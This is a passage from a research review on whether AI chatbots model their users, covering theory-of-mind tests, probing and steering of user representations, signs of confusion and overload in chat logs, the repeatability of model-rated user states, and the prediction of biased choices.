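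GPT-5 also did better than the 40 human participants, who had all passed a simple screening task. Companies have released stronger models since these studies, so the scores probably understate what the best systems can now do. Recognising what a character in a short text knows is largely solved for the leading models. The models have quickly become better at using that knowledge, but their results still vary from one test to the next. Longer reasoning does not reliably fix this. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same series. The reasoning models did better on one benchmark, worse in every pairing on another, and worse in most comparisons on a third.

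### Do these benchmarks measure theory of mind?

Critics accept that models answer many of these questions correctly but doubt that they do so by reasoning about minds. The Sally and Anne story appears in many textbooks and web pages, so a model trained on them could complete it from memory. A story's structure or a single verb can also hint at the answer. Some benchmarks also contain mistakes, so *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) uses corrected versions.

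Saxena and colleagues cite two conditions for a valid task that the psychologists François Quesque and Yves Rossetti proposed in 2020. The task must require people to distinguish another person's mental state from their own knowledge, and simpler processes, such as association or keyword matching, must not be enough to solve it. The Sally and Anne story meets the first condition. It may also meet the second for a child who has never heard it, but it clearly doesn't for a model that has processed thousands of retellings. A test that provides good evidence about a four-year-old can therefore provide poor evidence about a chatbot.

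Newer tests weaken this objection but do not remove it. No textbook contains the word game or the room-moving tasks in a form that a model could repeat, and a model needs something more general than a memorised plot to do well on all of them. But Slater and colleagues found that GPT-5's performance varied more than people's between settings, such as a hotel and a wedding reception. Someone who understands how beliefs form should do about equally well in both. The researchers suggest that models may not have a single general ability and may rely more on associations between words. They also note that their results cannot show whether models and people solve the tasks in similar ways.

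Much of the disagreement depends on what "theory of mind" means. If it means a process like the human one, test scores can't settle the question, because different processes can give the same answers. If it means predicting what people believe and do in unfamiliar situations, the leading models can do much of this, but it is hard to predict where they will fail. The second meaning matters more to a user who wants a clear explanation.

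Even a valid story test differs from a chatbot's job in how much information it provides. A model reading the story learns that the crisps are mouldy and can easily work out that Mary could not have known. A chatbot is not told what the pension saver has misread and has to infer it from a few typed sentences. The next question is whether models form such an estimate at all.

### Reading a user model from activations

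While a language model processes text, it represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers and revises the list in dozens of successive layers. These numbers are called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the user's education, from them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes for users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot model from Meta. They worked in four steps:

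1. They needed conversations with known labels, and real ones were not available. They had two language models play users with a given attribute, such as a user who had been to college, and collected 13,900 conversations.
2. They ran each conversation through the chatbot model, added the words "I think the [attribute] of this user is", and recorded the activations at the end of that phrase. Each layer gave a list of 5,120 numbers.
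3. They trained a probe for each category within an attribute, such as "college and beyond". The probe gives each activation a weight, adds up the weighted activations and converts the total into a probability.
4. They tested the probes on the fifth of the conversations that they had kept out of training.

The probe computes *p* = σ(*θ* · *x*), where *x* is the list of activations, *θ* is the list of weights and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only *θ* and leaves the language model unchanged. The best probes were right 98 per cent of the time for age, 94 per cent for gender, 96 per cent for education and 97 per cent for socioeconomic status.

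A high probe score shows that the information is present in the model's activations. It doesn't show that the model uses it, because the probe is a separately trained classifier. Activations contain traces of nearly everything in the text, including much that never affects the reply.

### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a representation affects the reply by altering the representation and seeing what changes, a method called steering. A probe's weights define a direction *v* in the space of activations along which the probe's estimate rises. While the model is writing, the researchers replace its activations *x* with *x* + *Nv*, where *N* is the strength of the intervention, and leave the user's words unchanged.

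Chen and colleagues did this in ten of the model's layers. They used a second set of probes, trained on activations from the end of the user's message, because these steered the model better than the first set. For each attribute they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style hair for a formal event. They generated two replies to each question, for example one steered towards a male user and one towards a female user, and asked GPT-4 which was which. GPT-4 matched the replies correctly in 93 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the attribute.

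Some of the effects were harmful. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it towards treating the user as someone of low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. This goes well beyond adapting the style of an answer, and a user who saw only the second reply would have had no reason to suspect the change.

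The team then built a dashboard that showed the four estimates beside the chat and let users correct them. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Many enjoyed it, and participants strongly agreed that they wanted to see the user model (an average of 6.11 out of 7). Five were uncomfortable seeing the system's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy. Nearly half used the controls to uncover biased replies. One participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. Three people got more detailed answers after changing their gender to male on the dashboard.

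After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average. But all 19 participants had degrees and nearly all were between 18 and 34, so they fell into the same category for education and almost certainly for age. A rule that labelled everybody an adult woman with a degree would have been right about 86 per cent of the time. Averaged over all turns, the estimates were also less accurate for women (58.6 per cent) than for men (70.4 per cent).

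The probe's mistakes were more informative. One man had not mentioned his gender, and the chatbot kept recommending dresses. The dashboard listed him as female. The researchers saw several cases like this, where the estimate was wrong about the user but consistent with the chatbot's replies. If the model had ignored the information the probe picked up, the probe's errors should not have matched the model's behaviour in this way.

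### Could the wording explain the probes?

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (October 2026) reanalysed the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released. Garg argues that a probe's score means little without a floor, the score that a much simpler method gets from the same text. The simple method here counted words, pairs of words and short runs of letters. It predicted the attributes about as well as the probes did, without access to the language model's activations.

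| Attribute | Probe accuracy, Chen and colleagues | Accuracy from wording alone, Garg | Steering success, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The reason is that the researchers had instructed the language models that wrote the conversations to make each user's attribute show, so a "child" might mention homework and bedtime. The word counter was almost as accurate when it was given only the user's messages. It had also partly learned the style of the model that wrote each conversation. When Garg trained it on conversations by one of the two models and tested it on those by the other, accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 per cent.

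LLaMa2Chat-13B may still have a user model. A probe would score about 98 per cent if the model inferred that the user was a child, but it could score about the same if the model inferred nothing about the user and merely carried forward the words "homework" and "bedtime". The test cannot distinguish these cases because the simple method leaves almost no room for improvement. Garg writes that these accuracies "can neither establish nor rule out" an internal representation of the user's attributes.

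Other probes pass the same check. Earlier work by other researchers trained probes to identify true statements about which of two numbers is larger. Those probes also identified correct translations from Spanish with 97 per cent accuracy, while a classifier based on wording scored 49 per cent on the same transfer, no better than chance. A comparable result for user models would require conversations in which the user's education shows only in the meaning of what they write, such as which steps of an argument they leave out, and not in their vocabulary.

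Steering can change the model's reply while the user's words stay the same. Word counts cannot explain that change, so the directions that Chen and colleagues found do influence what the model writes. Garg did not test this and describes the floor as a complement to such experiments. The directions could still influence the reply without representing a belief about the user. Pushing the activations towards "older adult" might make the model more likely to write about retirement and gentle exercise, whoever is asking. A strong artificial push also doesn't show that the model relies on the same direction when nobody interferes. The case of the man who was offered dresses is some evidence that it does, although it comes from a few conversations.

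### Real conversations and passing states

*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reported probes that identified users' demographic groups with 100 per cent accuracy, but from introductions written for the purpose. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained similar probes on prompts with explicit cues about the user and tested them on natural conversations. The probes' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.98 on the prompts to about 0.4 on the conversations.

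Holmov and colleagues therefore started from about 27,000 real chats and added about 31,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies. They also trained the probe to predict the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, rather than the user's actual education or gender. One copy of the model processed the conversation. The method extracted 128 numbers from that copy's activations and inserted them into the activations of a second copy, which otherwise received only the question. Training adjusted the extraction and insertion until the second copy gave the same answers as the first. Since the second copy had no other access to the conversation, the 128 numbers had to encode what the first copy had inferred about the user.

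On natural conversations, probes trained this way scored about 0.7. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering through the same numbers switched 78 per cent of answers to the chosen category, compared with 21 per cent for ordinary steering and 13 per cent for a random push of the same size. This steering also changed 37 per cent of answers about other attributes, so the model does not represent each attribute of a user separately. Changing its estimate of a user's income, for instance, might also change its estimate of their education.

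The strongest evidence is that Holmov and colleagues could change whether the model refused the same harmful request by changing the intention it attributed to the user. This is hard to explain unless something like an estimate of the user affects the reply. The other steering results are less surprising, since the training had rewarded changes to those multiple-choice answers. The study covers three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and its labels don't measure whether the model is right about the user. If a model mistook a tired specialist for a beginner, that would count as a success as long as the probe's output was "beginner".

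Most of this research concerns lasting traits, while artificial empathy also depends on passing states. Some attributes in the study by Holmov and colleagues, such as the user's trust in AI, can change during a conversation, but nobody appears to have published a comparable probe for confusion or overload. Building one would be harder because researchers would need conversations in which real users had reported being confused at particular moments. They would also need a baseline that uses only the users' wording, since a classifier that looks for "I don't get it" would find many of those moments without any model of the user. A steering test would then have to show that raising the model's estimate of confusion makes it go back to the step the user misunderstood, not just soften its tone.

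*When Context Changes* (2026) used probes to read the latest value of something that changes during a dialogue, and warns that a probe can recover the new value even when the model replies with an old one. A chatbot's activations might also encode that a user is no longer confused, while the chatbot keeps explaining.

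## How accurately can AI systems detect confusion and overload in a conversation?

Only people who run a model themselves can read its activations. The text of a conversation is easier to obtain, and it records how users react when they do not understand a reply. Researchers have searched this text for signs of trouble and have asked language models to rate the user's state directly.

### Signs of trouble in the text

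When a conversation breaks down, people repeat themselves, rephrase or ask what the other person meant, which linguists call conversational repair. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) sorts chatbot users' negative feedback into four types: repeating or rephrasing a request, correcting the model, objecting without supplying a correction, and asking for clarification. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026), which describes a system built at Amazon to find faults in AI agents, adds signs such as angry wording, a thumbs-down and leaving the session. It cites earlier work in which signs of dissatisfaction appeared about twice as often as signs of satisfaction.

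These signs are only indirect evidence of cognitive load. A user may repeat a question because the answer overloaded them, because the chatbot ignored half of the question, or because they want to see a second version. Corrections are just as ambiguous. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. That user understood the recipe and was adding a requirement. When the team had a language model sort real feedback, it classified only 47.9 per cent as concerning a fault that would matter to everybody who asked the same question. Leaving is the most ambiguous sign, because people close the window both when they have given up and when they have what they came for.

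Overload can also leave no trace in the conversation. Asking for clarification takes effort, and the person has to know which part they missed. The pension saver who has lost track of a dozen figures may write "thanks, that's helpful" and end the conversation. Counting repairs therefore tends to undercount overload, probably more than it undercounts confusion, because a confused person has something specific to ask about.

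### 84,000 conversations about money and health

Wang, Bilal and Zaman of Stripe Partners, a British research consultancy, applied two such signs to more than 84,000 real conversations in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (September 2026). The conversations came from people in the United States who had agreed to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories from July to October 2025 in return for payment. About 43,100 were about finance and 41,500 about health, and nearly all were with ChatGPT.

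The first sign was a repeated prompt. A program removed common words and word endings from each of the user's messages, compared the message with every earlier one in the conversation, and took the highest of three scores:

- how closely the two strings of letters match;
- the number of words the messages share, divided by the number of different words in both together;
- 0.85 times the number of shared words, divided by the number of different words in the shorter message.

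A score of 0.72 or more counted as a repetition. Suppose the pension saver asks "Is the lump sum taxed?" and later "Is the lump sum taxed if I move abroad?" The second message contains every content word of the first, so the third score is 0.85 and the program records a repetition, although the saver is asking a new question. If the saver writes "So the government takes some of it?", the program finds no shared words and records no repetition, although the saver may well be confused.

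The second sign was a request for clarification that followed a confusing reply. Wang and colleagues counted only requests about the answer ("I don't get your answer"), not those about the subject ("what does this term mean"). They trained a small language model to tell the two apart, and it scored 0.971 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Some of the messages in its training and test data were synthetic, so it may do worse on real ones. Even so, recognising confusion that a user has put into words is one of the easier parts of the task.

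The team then fitted 12 statistical models. For each sign, they fitted one model that estimated the effect of each feature of the chatbot's replies separately and one that also allowed some features to change each other's effect. They fitted this pair once for finance and twice for health, grouping the health conversations first by broad topic and then by disease. The models adjusted for the user's goal, the topic, the chatbot, and the length and readability of the user's messages.

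The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20 in 100 conversations contained a repetition, the odds would be 0.25. An odds ratio of 2.13 would raise them to 0.53, or about 35 conversations in 100. For each of four kinds of goal, the table gives the odds ratio for conversations with that goal compared with conversations without it.

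| User's goal | Finance: repeated prompt | Finance: clarification | Health: repeated prompt | Health: clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a simple fact | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Learning about a subject | 1.80 | 2.57 | 0.99 (not significant) | 1.31 |
| Comparing options | 1.36 | 1.81 | 1.44 | 0.90 (not significant) |
| Complex research | 2.13 | 1.28 | 1.71 | 1.22 (not significant) |

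Users showed less trouble on both signs, and in both fields, when they were looking up a fact. They showed a lot of trouble when they were learning about finance, even though they were not asking the chatbot to decide anything. Wang and colleagues conclude that how much authority a person gives an AI system is separate from how much mental work the person still has to do. This fits cognitive load theory, since a learner has to relate many unfamiliar elements to one another.

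Longer replies went with fewer repeated prompts in both fields. The odds ratio was 0.997 per word, so the odds of a repeated prompt were about a quarter lower for every 100 extra words. Readability, which the team measured from the length of words and sentences, had no significant relation to repetition. Headings, bullet points and bold type went with slightly more repetition in both fields but with fewer requests for clarification in health, which suggests that repetition and requests for clarification do not measure the same underlying difficulty.

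The clearest pattern involved variety of vocabulary, which the team measured as the average number of words a text runs before the share of different words drops below 72 per cent. Among short replies, more varied vocabulary went with clearly less repetition, but the advantage shrank as replies grew longer and disappeared at about 600 words. This pattern appeared in both finance and health, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Some other combinations were significant only in finance, where longer replies went with fewer requests for clarification if their content was thin and more if it was dense. Those two trends crossed at 150 to 200 words. Wang and colleagues warn against treating either of these lengths as a general limit.

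The researchers propose that a reply has a "complexity budget", so that a reader can cope with rich vocabulary or a long reply but struggles with both at once. The idea is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it because nobody assigned replies to users at random. People who ask harder questions get different replies, and they might have struggled with any reply. The statistical models also did not adjust for the number of turns. A long conversation offers more chances to repeat something, and somebody doing complex research probably writes more messages than somebody looking up an interest rate. Gemini users had about four times the odds of repeating a prompt, but this may not be due to Gemini itself, because people chose their own chatbot and may have used the two for different things.

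The result for length also shows that these signs can be poor measures of cognitive load. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which longer dialogue and more information raised people's cognitive load and made them more inclined to stop using the system. In the chat histories, however, longer replies were associated with less repetition. Both findings can be true because a long reply may answer the next question in advance but still tire the reader, or it may tire readers so much that they leave without asking anything. A chatbot that learned to minimise repeated prompts could therefore write longer replies and overload its users more.

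### Does a model give the same answer twice?

A system can give a language model the conversation and ask how frustrated, engaged or confused the user is, instead of relying on repairs. To be useful, the answer should at least be the same when the model processes the conversation again.

*Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States*, which researchers at the telecoms company Orange published in May 2026, tested this on recordings and accurate transcripts of 15 call-centre calls. The researchers cut the calls, which totalled 52 minutes, into 552 segments. Three models that accept both sound and text (GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) rated every segment four times under identical conditions. The analysis covered 213 metrics, from the number of words in a turn to the customer's personality.

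The researchers measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between segments, as opposed to differences between runs on the same segment. It is 1 if every run gives the same scores and about 0 if the scores are pure noise. Let *B* be the mean square between segments, a measure of how much the segments' scores differ, *W* the mean square within segments, a measure of how much repeated scores for one segment differ, and *k* the number of runs. Then:

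reliability of a single run = (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + (*k* − 1)*W*)

reliability of the average of *k* runs = (*B* − *W*) / *B*

With *B* = 5, *W* = 1 and four runs, the first formula gives 4/8, or 0.50, and the second gives 4/5, or 0.80. Averaging raises the figure without making the model itself any steadier. At 0.50, half of the variation in single scores is noise. Averaging four runs cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter, leaving 0.25 units of noise for every unit of real variation, and 1/1.25 is 0.80. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rating of user frustration showed nearly the same increase, from 0.554 for one run to 0.833 for four.

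A company comparing customers' frustration in March and April can use averages, but a chatbot deciding how to word its next reply usually has only one estimate. If that estimate has a reliability of 0.55, the chatbot may apologise in one run and carry on briskly in another, in response to the same message. Running the estimate several times in parallel and averaging the results would make it more consistent, but this would take more computation and the average could still be wrong.

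The researchers called a metric excellent if its reliability was at least 0.90. For single runs, 46 metrics reached this level with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 88 with GPT-4o audio and 126 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 31 of the 213 did with all three. Averaging over four runs raised that last number to 89. The scores for individual metrics suggest that most of the 31 were counts of words, turns and questions. The table compares two of these counts with ratings that would be more useful for detecting when a user is struggling.

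| Metric (reliability of a single run) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the current turn | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Number of questions | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.977 |
| Turns spent on clarification | 0.399 | 0.996 | 0.842 |
| Conversation going round in a loop | 0.779 | 0.990 | 0.801 |
| User's frustration | 0.554 | 1.000 | 0.658 |
| Change in emotional arousal since the last turn | 0.013 | −0.048 | 0.173 |

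Most of the metrics that passed don't require a language model, since a few lines of ordinary code can count words without error. The results were worst for changes in emotion from one turn to the next. This is a problem for artificial empathy, because a system has to detect those changes to adapt to a user's passing states.

A few high scores may also be partly due to the set-up. GPT-4o audio rated customers' personality traits with a reliability of 0.999 or higher, but the models had to enter −1 whenever the call-centre consultant was speaking. The consultants' segments therefore differ sharply from the customers' segments however a model rates the customers, and that difference alone raises the reliability coefficient.

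All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. The rise from 46 to 126 metrics between two versions of Gemini suggests that current models would be steadier still. But the newer Gemini did worse on personality and personalisation, where four of the 12 metrics were excellent, down from 11 with the older version.

### Repeatable is not the same as right

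A score's reliability limits its validity, which is how well it measures what it should. If the noise is random, the score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A frustration rating with a reliability of 0.50 could correlate with people's actual frustration at no more than about 0.71. Higher reliability raises this limit, but the score can still be inaccurate.

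The Orange researchers' one check beyond repeatability was to compare the three models with one another. Of the 31 metrics that were steady in every model, only nine had nearly identical values in all three pairs of models. Of the 89 that were steady after averaging, 19 did. If two models are each consistent but disagree about the same caller, at least one of them is wrong.

The study deliberately omits a comparison with human judges because, the researchers argue, people are not a stable reference point for such interpretations. That objection is fair for a loose term like "engagement", on which two supervisors might never agree, but it is weaker for confusion, because confused people know that something does not make sense and can say so.

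A good comparison would check people's and models' readings of the same conversations against what the users reported at the time. Neither the call-centre study nor the study of 84,000 conversations includes such reports. The 0.971 that Wang and colleagues obtained for clarification requests measures agreement with human annotators, who also had only the text. It shows that a small model can stand in for a human reader when the user says outright that a reply was confusing, but it doesn't show how often either would spot a user who is confused and says nothing.

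### Forecasting workload from the task

A system could also estimate overload without observing the user, by working out how demanding a task or reply would be for a typical person. Kuo and colleagues took this approach with a model that predicted people's NASA-TLX workload ratings. The tasks were solving a mystery with a chatbot, writing an email from information in an attachment, and buying items on a shopping website, with 54 people on each task. Each person did a plain version of their task, an inherently harder version, and a clumsily presented version. In the clumsy email version, for instance, the attachment was a wall of text with irrelevant anecdotes.

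The model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then rated the same tasks under four sets of instructions. It answered either as an AI estimating a human's workload or as an imagined human, and it either only read the materials or carried out the task first. In all three tasks, its scores correlated best with people's when it answered as an imagined human and carried out the task first. The table compares the model's average totals in that condition with the human averages, on a scale from 0 to 600.

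| Task | Rated by | Plain version | Harder version | Clumsy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 288 | 318 | 308 |
| Email | Model | 57 | 92 | 112 |
| Website | People | 122 | 158 | 201 |
| Website | Model | 119 | 185 | 150 |
| Chatbot | People | 277 | 345 | 314 |
| Chatbot | Model | 102 | 138 | 133 |

Correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, and the model's scores were far too low on the email and chatbot tasks. People rated the plain email task five times as demanding as the model did. The instructions that produced the best correlations also produced the lowest totals on both tasks, so those totals were the furthest from the human ones. A language model writes an email with little trouble, and imagining a human does not seem to have corrected for this. Kuo and colleagues reduced the error by fitting a straight line that converts the model's scores into human ones.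 But they tested the line on the same scores they used to fit it, so it may work less well on a new task.

Under every set of instructions, the model recognised that both altered versions were more demanding than the plain one, but it made mistakes about which was worse. On the website, it wrongly ranked complexity as more demanding than poor layout and overlooked that item names appeared only when the user moved the pointer over a picture. It also reversed people's order for the email task, as did Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5, but that case is less clear because people's averages for the two versions differed by only nine points, which was not statistically significant. The model's order matched that of 16 of the 54 people in the email task and 11 of the 54 in the website task.

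Carrying out the task also changed how much extra workload the model predicted for the clumsy versions. The clumsy email attachment added 21 points to people's ratings. When the model answered as an imagined human after only reading the materials, it predicted an increase of 160 points. After writing the email, it predicted 54. For the website, the model overestimated the increase before doing the task and underestimated it by at least as much afterward. The clumsy chatbot, which added restatements and summaries, raised people's ratings by 38 points. The model predicted an increase of 23 after reading the chatbot's instructions and 31 after going through the conversation. Designers who review a chatbot's instructions without using it for half an hour may also underestimate how much work it adds for users.

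This kind of forecast could help a chatbot compare two drafts of a reply before sending one. But it applies to a typical reader, so it would miss a user who is overloaded because they have slept badly or have already read the leaflet three times. To detect that overload, the system has to analyze what the user writes.

### Do models notice dissatisfaction and contradictions?

Users' complaints contain information that models often fail to find by themselves. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked two models to improve replies that real users had objected to, with and without showing them the objection. Seeing it raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 per cent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 per cent for the smaller one. These figures are rough, because the model that judged whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and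 1 is perfect agreement). But the effect also appeared when the researchers planted errors in good replies, where the agreement was much better (0.81). In that test, seeing the objection raised the smaller model's success rate from 42.7 to 77.9 per cent.

The same experiment showed that when a company uses one model to check another, the checker can approve a reply that leaves the user's problem unsolved. The researchers selected the real cases in which the reply written with the user's objection fixed the problem and the reply written without it did not. They then asked a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reply was better. It chose the one that fixed the problem in only 34 per cent of cases for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller one.

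These results concern how useful complaints are once someone has extracted them, not how often a chatbot notices one unprompted. The same is true of Zhao and colleagues' main figures. Their system found the step that had caused a failure in 72.7 per cent of cases and led to a working fix in 82 per cent, but all 60 cases were synthetic and already contained a sign of dissatisfaction. Dissatisfaction is easier to detect in an invented user who writes "no, that's the old policy" than in a real one who switches to a search engine without complaining.

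Contradictory requests test more directly whether a system can detect confusion. Users who have lost track of their own requirements may ask for something that conflicts with them, without showing annoyance. In one example from *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026), a user plans a trip with their wife and children and then asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. The researchers gave 16 models a small set of such conversations in English and Chinese. When the models simply replied, they recognised the conflict in 20 per cent of cases on average, and the best model did so in 32 per cent. Otherwise, they usually followed the latest request.

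The researchers then asked the models directly to classify each message as a normal continuation, an open change of plan or a hidden conflict. On average, the models found only 25 per cent of the hidden conflicts and labelled most of the rest as normal. Kimi K2.6 did best, with 53 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 found 40 per cent, up from 28 per cent in its replies, while GPT-5.5 found 12 per cent, down from 30. The models may have been unable to recognise the conflicts they missed, but some of the conflicts are debatable. For example, the parents may have booked a babysitter for the evening, in which case a model is right to treat the jazz show as a normal request.

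Training for this specific task helped a great deal. After training on data drawn from a set of 2,487 synthetic examples, Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 on the researchers' full benchmark. Model size is evidently not the main obstacle. The small model may have learned to look for conflicts in general, or it may have learned what these researchers count as a conflict. Only a test using conflicts confirmed by users themselves could distinguish between these possibilities.

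## Can an AI system tell when a user's reasoning is biased?

Biased reasoning is harder to confirm than a contradiction in a user's requests. Users can usually recognise a contradiction once somebody points it out, but people seldom notice bias in their own reasoning and so can't report it.

A single choice also seldom shows whether a person's reasoning is biased. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) used a version of a classic problem in which an accident has trapped 100 people in a tunnel and an official must choose between two plans. Plan A will save 25 people. Plan B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 100 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. A second version describes the same plans in terms of deaths, so that 75 people will die under plan A. People tend to prefer the certain plan when they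 read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths, which psychologists call a framing effect.

Suppose a user reads the first version and picks plan A. Both plans save 25 people on average, and someone who dislikes gambling with lives has a good reason to prefer the certain one. The choice shows bias only if the same person would have picked plan B after reading the version about deaths. A chatbot has only one version and one answer, so to detect bias it would have to determine what the user would have picked after reading the other version.

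Researchers avoid this problem by randomly splitting people into two groups and giving each group one version. If 70 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other choose plan A, the wording must have changed some people's choices, but the researchers can't tell from these figures which people it affected.

Calling a choice biased also assumes a standard of good reasoning. *CogBias* (2026), which studies bias in language models, uses tasks with a computable right answer, such as working out a probability from given evidence. Few of the decisions people bring to a chatbot have such an answer. The standard is sometimes debatable even in Pilli and Nallur's problems. In one, some participants read that public transport would cut their emissions, and the researchers counted a shift away from the car as a framing effect. But a person who changes their mind after learning about emissions may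 be taking new information into account.

### Looking for cues in the text

A system could look for wording that often accompanies bias. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) tested six leading models on a related task, searching 50 news articles for passages that might bias a reader. The nine types of passage included claims that rely on repetition, popularity or an expert's standing instead of evidence. The researchers left out confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, because it depends on the reader's beliefs as well as the passage.

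The models came close to human agreement on which types an article contained but were poor at locating the passages. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best model scored 0.22, compared with 0.50 between two trained annotators. Models also reacted to superficial cues, finding misuse of authority in an average of 30 articles, compared with 19 in the agreed human labels. Quoting an expert counts as misuse only if the expert's credentials replace evidence, which a model can judge only from the rest of the article.

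The pension saver's remark that everyone at work is taking the lump sum contains an equally obvious cue, but a chatbot that reacted to it would lecture many users who had thought their decision through.

### Does overload make people more biased?

If overload makes people more prone to bias, a system could at least identify when they are at risk. Pilli and Nallur tested this with 1,648 people in their January 2026 study. Each person talked to a chatbot and then faced one version of one of six choice problems. Three problems tested framing, and the other three tested status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is the current one.

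The simple dialogue consisted of easy questions, such as whether the person liked pop music. In the complex dialogue, people compared four options, such as four musicians. The fourth musician performed as many shows as the second and earned as much as the third, who earned half as much as the first. People also had to remember the fourth musician's details. They reported higher mental demand on the NASA-TLX questionnaire after the complex dialogue, by 0.85 standard deviations in the framing experiment and 1.08 in the status quo experiment.

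The researchers measured each bias with Cohen's *h*, which compares the proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of two groups that choose the same option:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

If half of one group chose an option, an *h* of 0.21 would mean that about 60 per cent of the other group chose it, and an *h* of 0.73 would mean about 83 per cent.

| Choice problem | Difference between versions | *h* after simple dialogue | *h* after complex dialogue |
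|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel rescue | Lives saved or lives lost | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Restaurant | Distance in miles or in minutes | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Car or public transport | With or without a note on emissions | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Road safety budget | Which split is the current one | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Inherited money | Which company already holds it | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Academic job | Which college employs the person | 0.46 | 0.58 |

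Pilli and Nallur conclude that complex dialogue strengthened the framing effect in the tunnel and transport problems but did not change status quo bias. They suspect that a choice between two options was too simple for cognitive load to affect status quo bias.

The evidence that load strengthens framing is weaker than the paper's significance tests suggest. Most of the framing groups had about 44 people, which gives *h* a standard error of √(1/44 + 1/44), or about 0.21, but the published confidence intervals imply roughly half that. The intervals also conflict with the paper's own *p*-values. For the tunnel problem after simple dialogue, the interval only just includes zero, which would normally mean a *p*-value near 0.05, but the paper reports 0.392. With the usual formula, the rise from 0.21 to 0.73 in the tunnel problem is about 1.7 standard errors and the rise in the transport problem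 is about 1.1, both below the conventional threshold of 1.96. Earlier experiments also found stronger framing effects under load, so the effect may well be real, but this study alone does not establish it.

### Can a model predict a biased choice?

Pilli and Nallur then had language models play each participant and predict that person's choice. In the first condition, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, received only the choice problem. The second condition added details such as the participant's age, sex and country, and the third also added the preceding dialogue.

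| Choice problem | Problem only | With personal details | With details and dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel rescue | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| Restaurant | 47% | 48% | 48% |
| Car or public transport | 34% | 47% | 63% |
| Road safety budget | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Inherited money | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Academic job | 61% | 56% | 53% |

The dialogue improved predictions in the transport and investment problems but not in the other four. Each problem had two options, so guessing would be right about half the time. The model did little better than that on the restaurant and academic job problems.

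Even the improvements don't show that the model understood individual participants. In one group of 44 people, who had the complex dialogue and no note on emissions, 38 chose the car. GPT-4.1 predicted public transport for all 44 when given only the problem, and the car for all 44 when given the dialogue. This raised its accuracy from 14 to 86 per cent, though it still didn't distinguish between participants. When the researchers replaced participants' replies in the transcripts with random text, accuracy hardly changed. The model evidently relied on the structure of the dialogue and very little on what each person had written.

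Predicting a choice is different from diagnosing bias. Because most people keep their current job, a model can correctly predict that a user will too, whether the user stays out of habit or because their children are settled at school. To diagnose bias, the system would need evidence that this user would choose differently if the other job were the current one. It could get some evidence by asking the question twice, with each job presented as the current one, but a user who noticed the repetition might give the same answer just to appear consistent.

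Predictions for groups can still help designers find wording likely to sway people, provided the model's biases resemble human ones. The paper contradicts itself on whether they do. Its abstract says the models reproduced the interaction between load and bias, but its results section says they struggled to do so unless the researchers told them to act biased.

The tables show that neither statement is quite right. By the paper's tests, load strengthened people's framing effect in the tunnel and transport problems. When GPT-4.1 was told only that it was a study participant, or was asked to answer naturally as a human, its framing effect grew in the tunnel problem but shrank in the transport problem. When it was told to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases", the effect grew significantly in the transport problem but not in the tunnel problem. Each instruction reproduced one of the two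 human results, but also produced at least one significant change where people had shown none.

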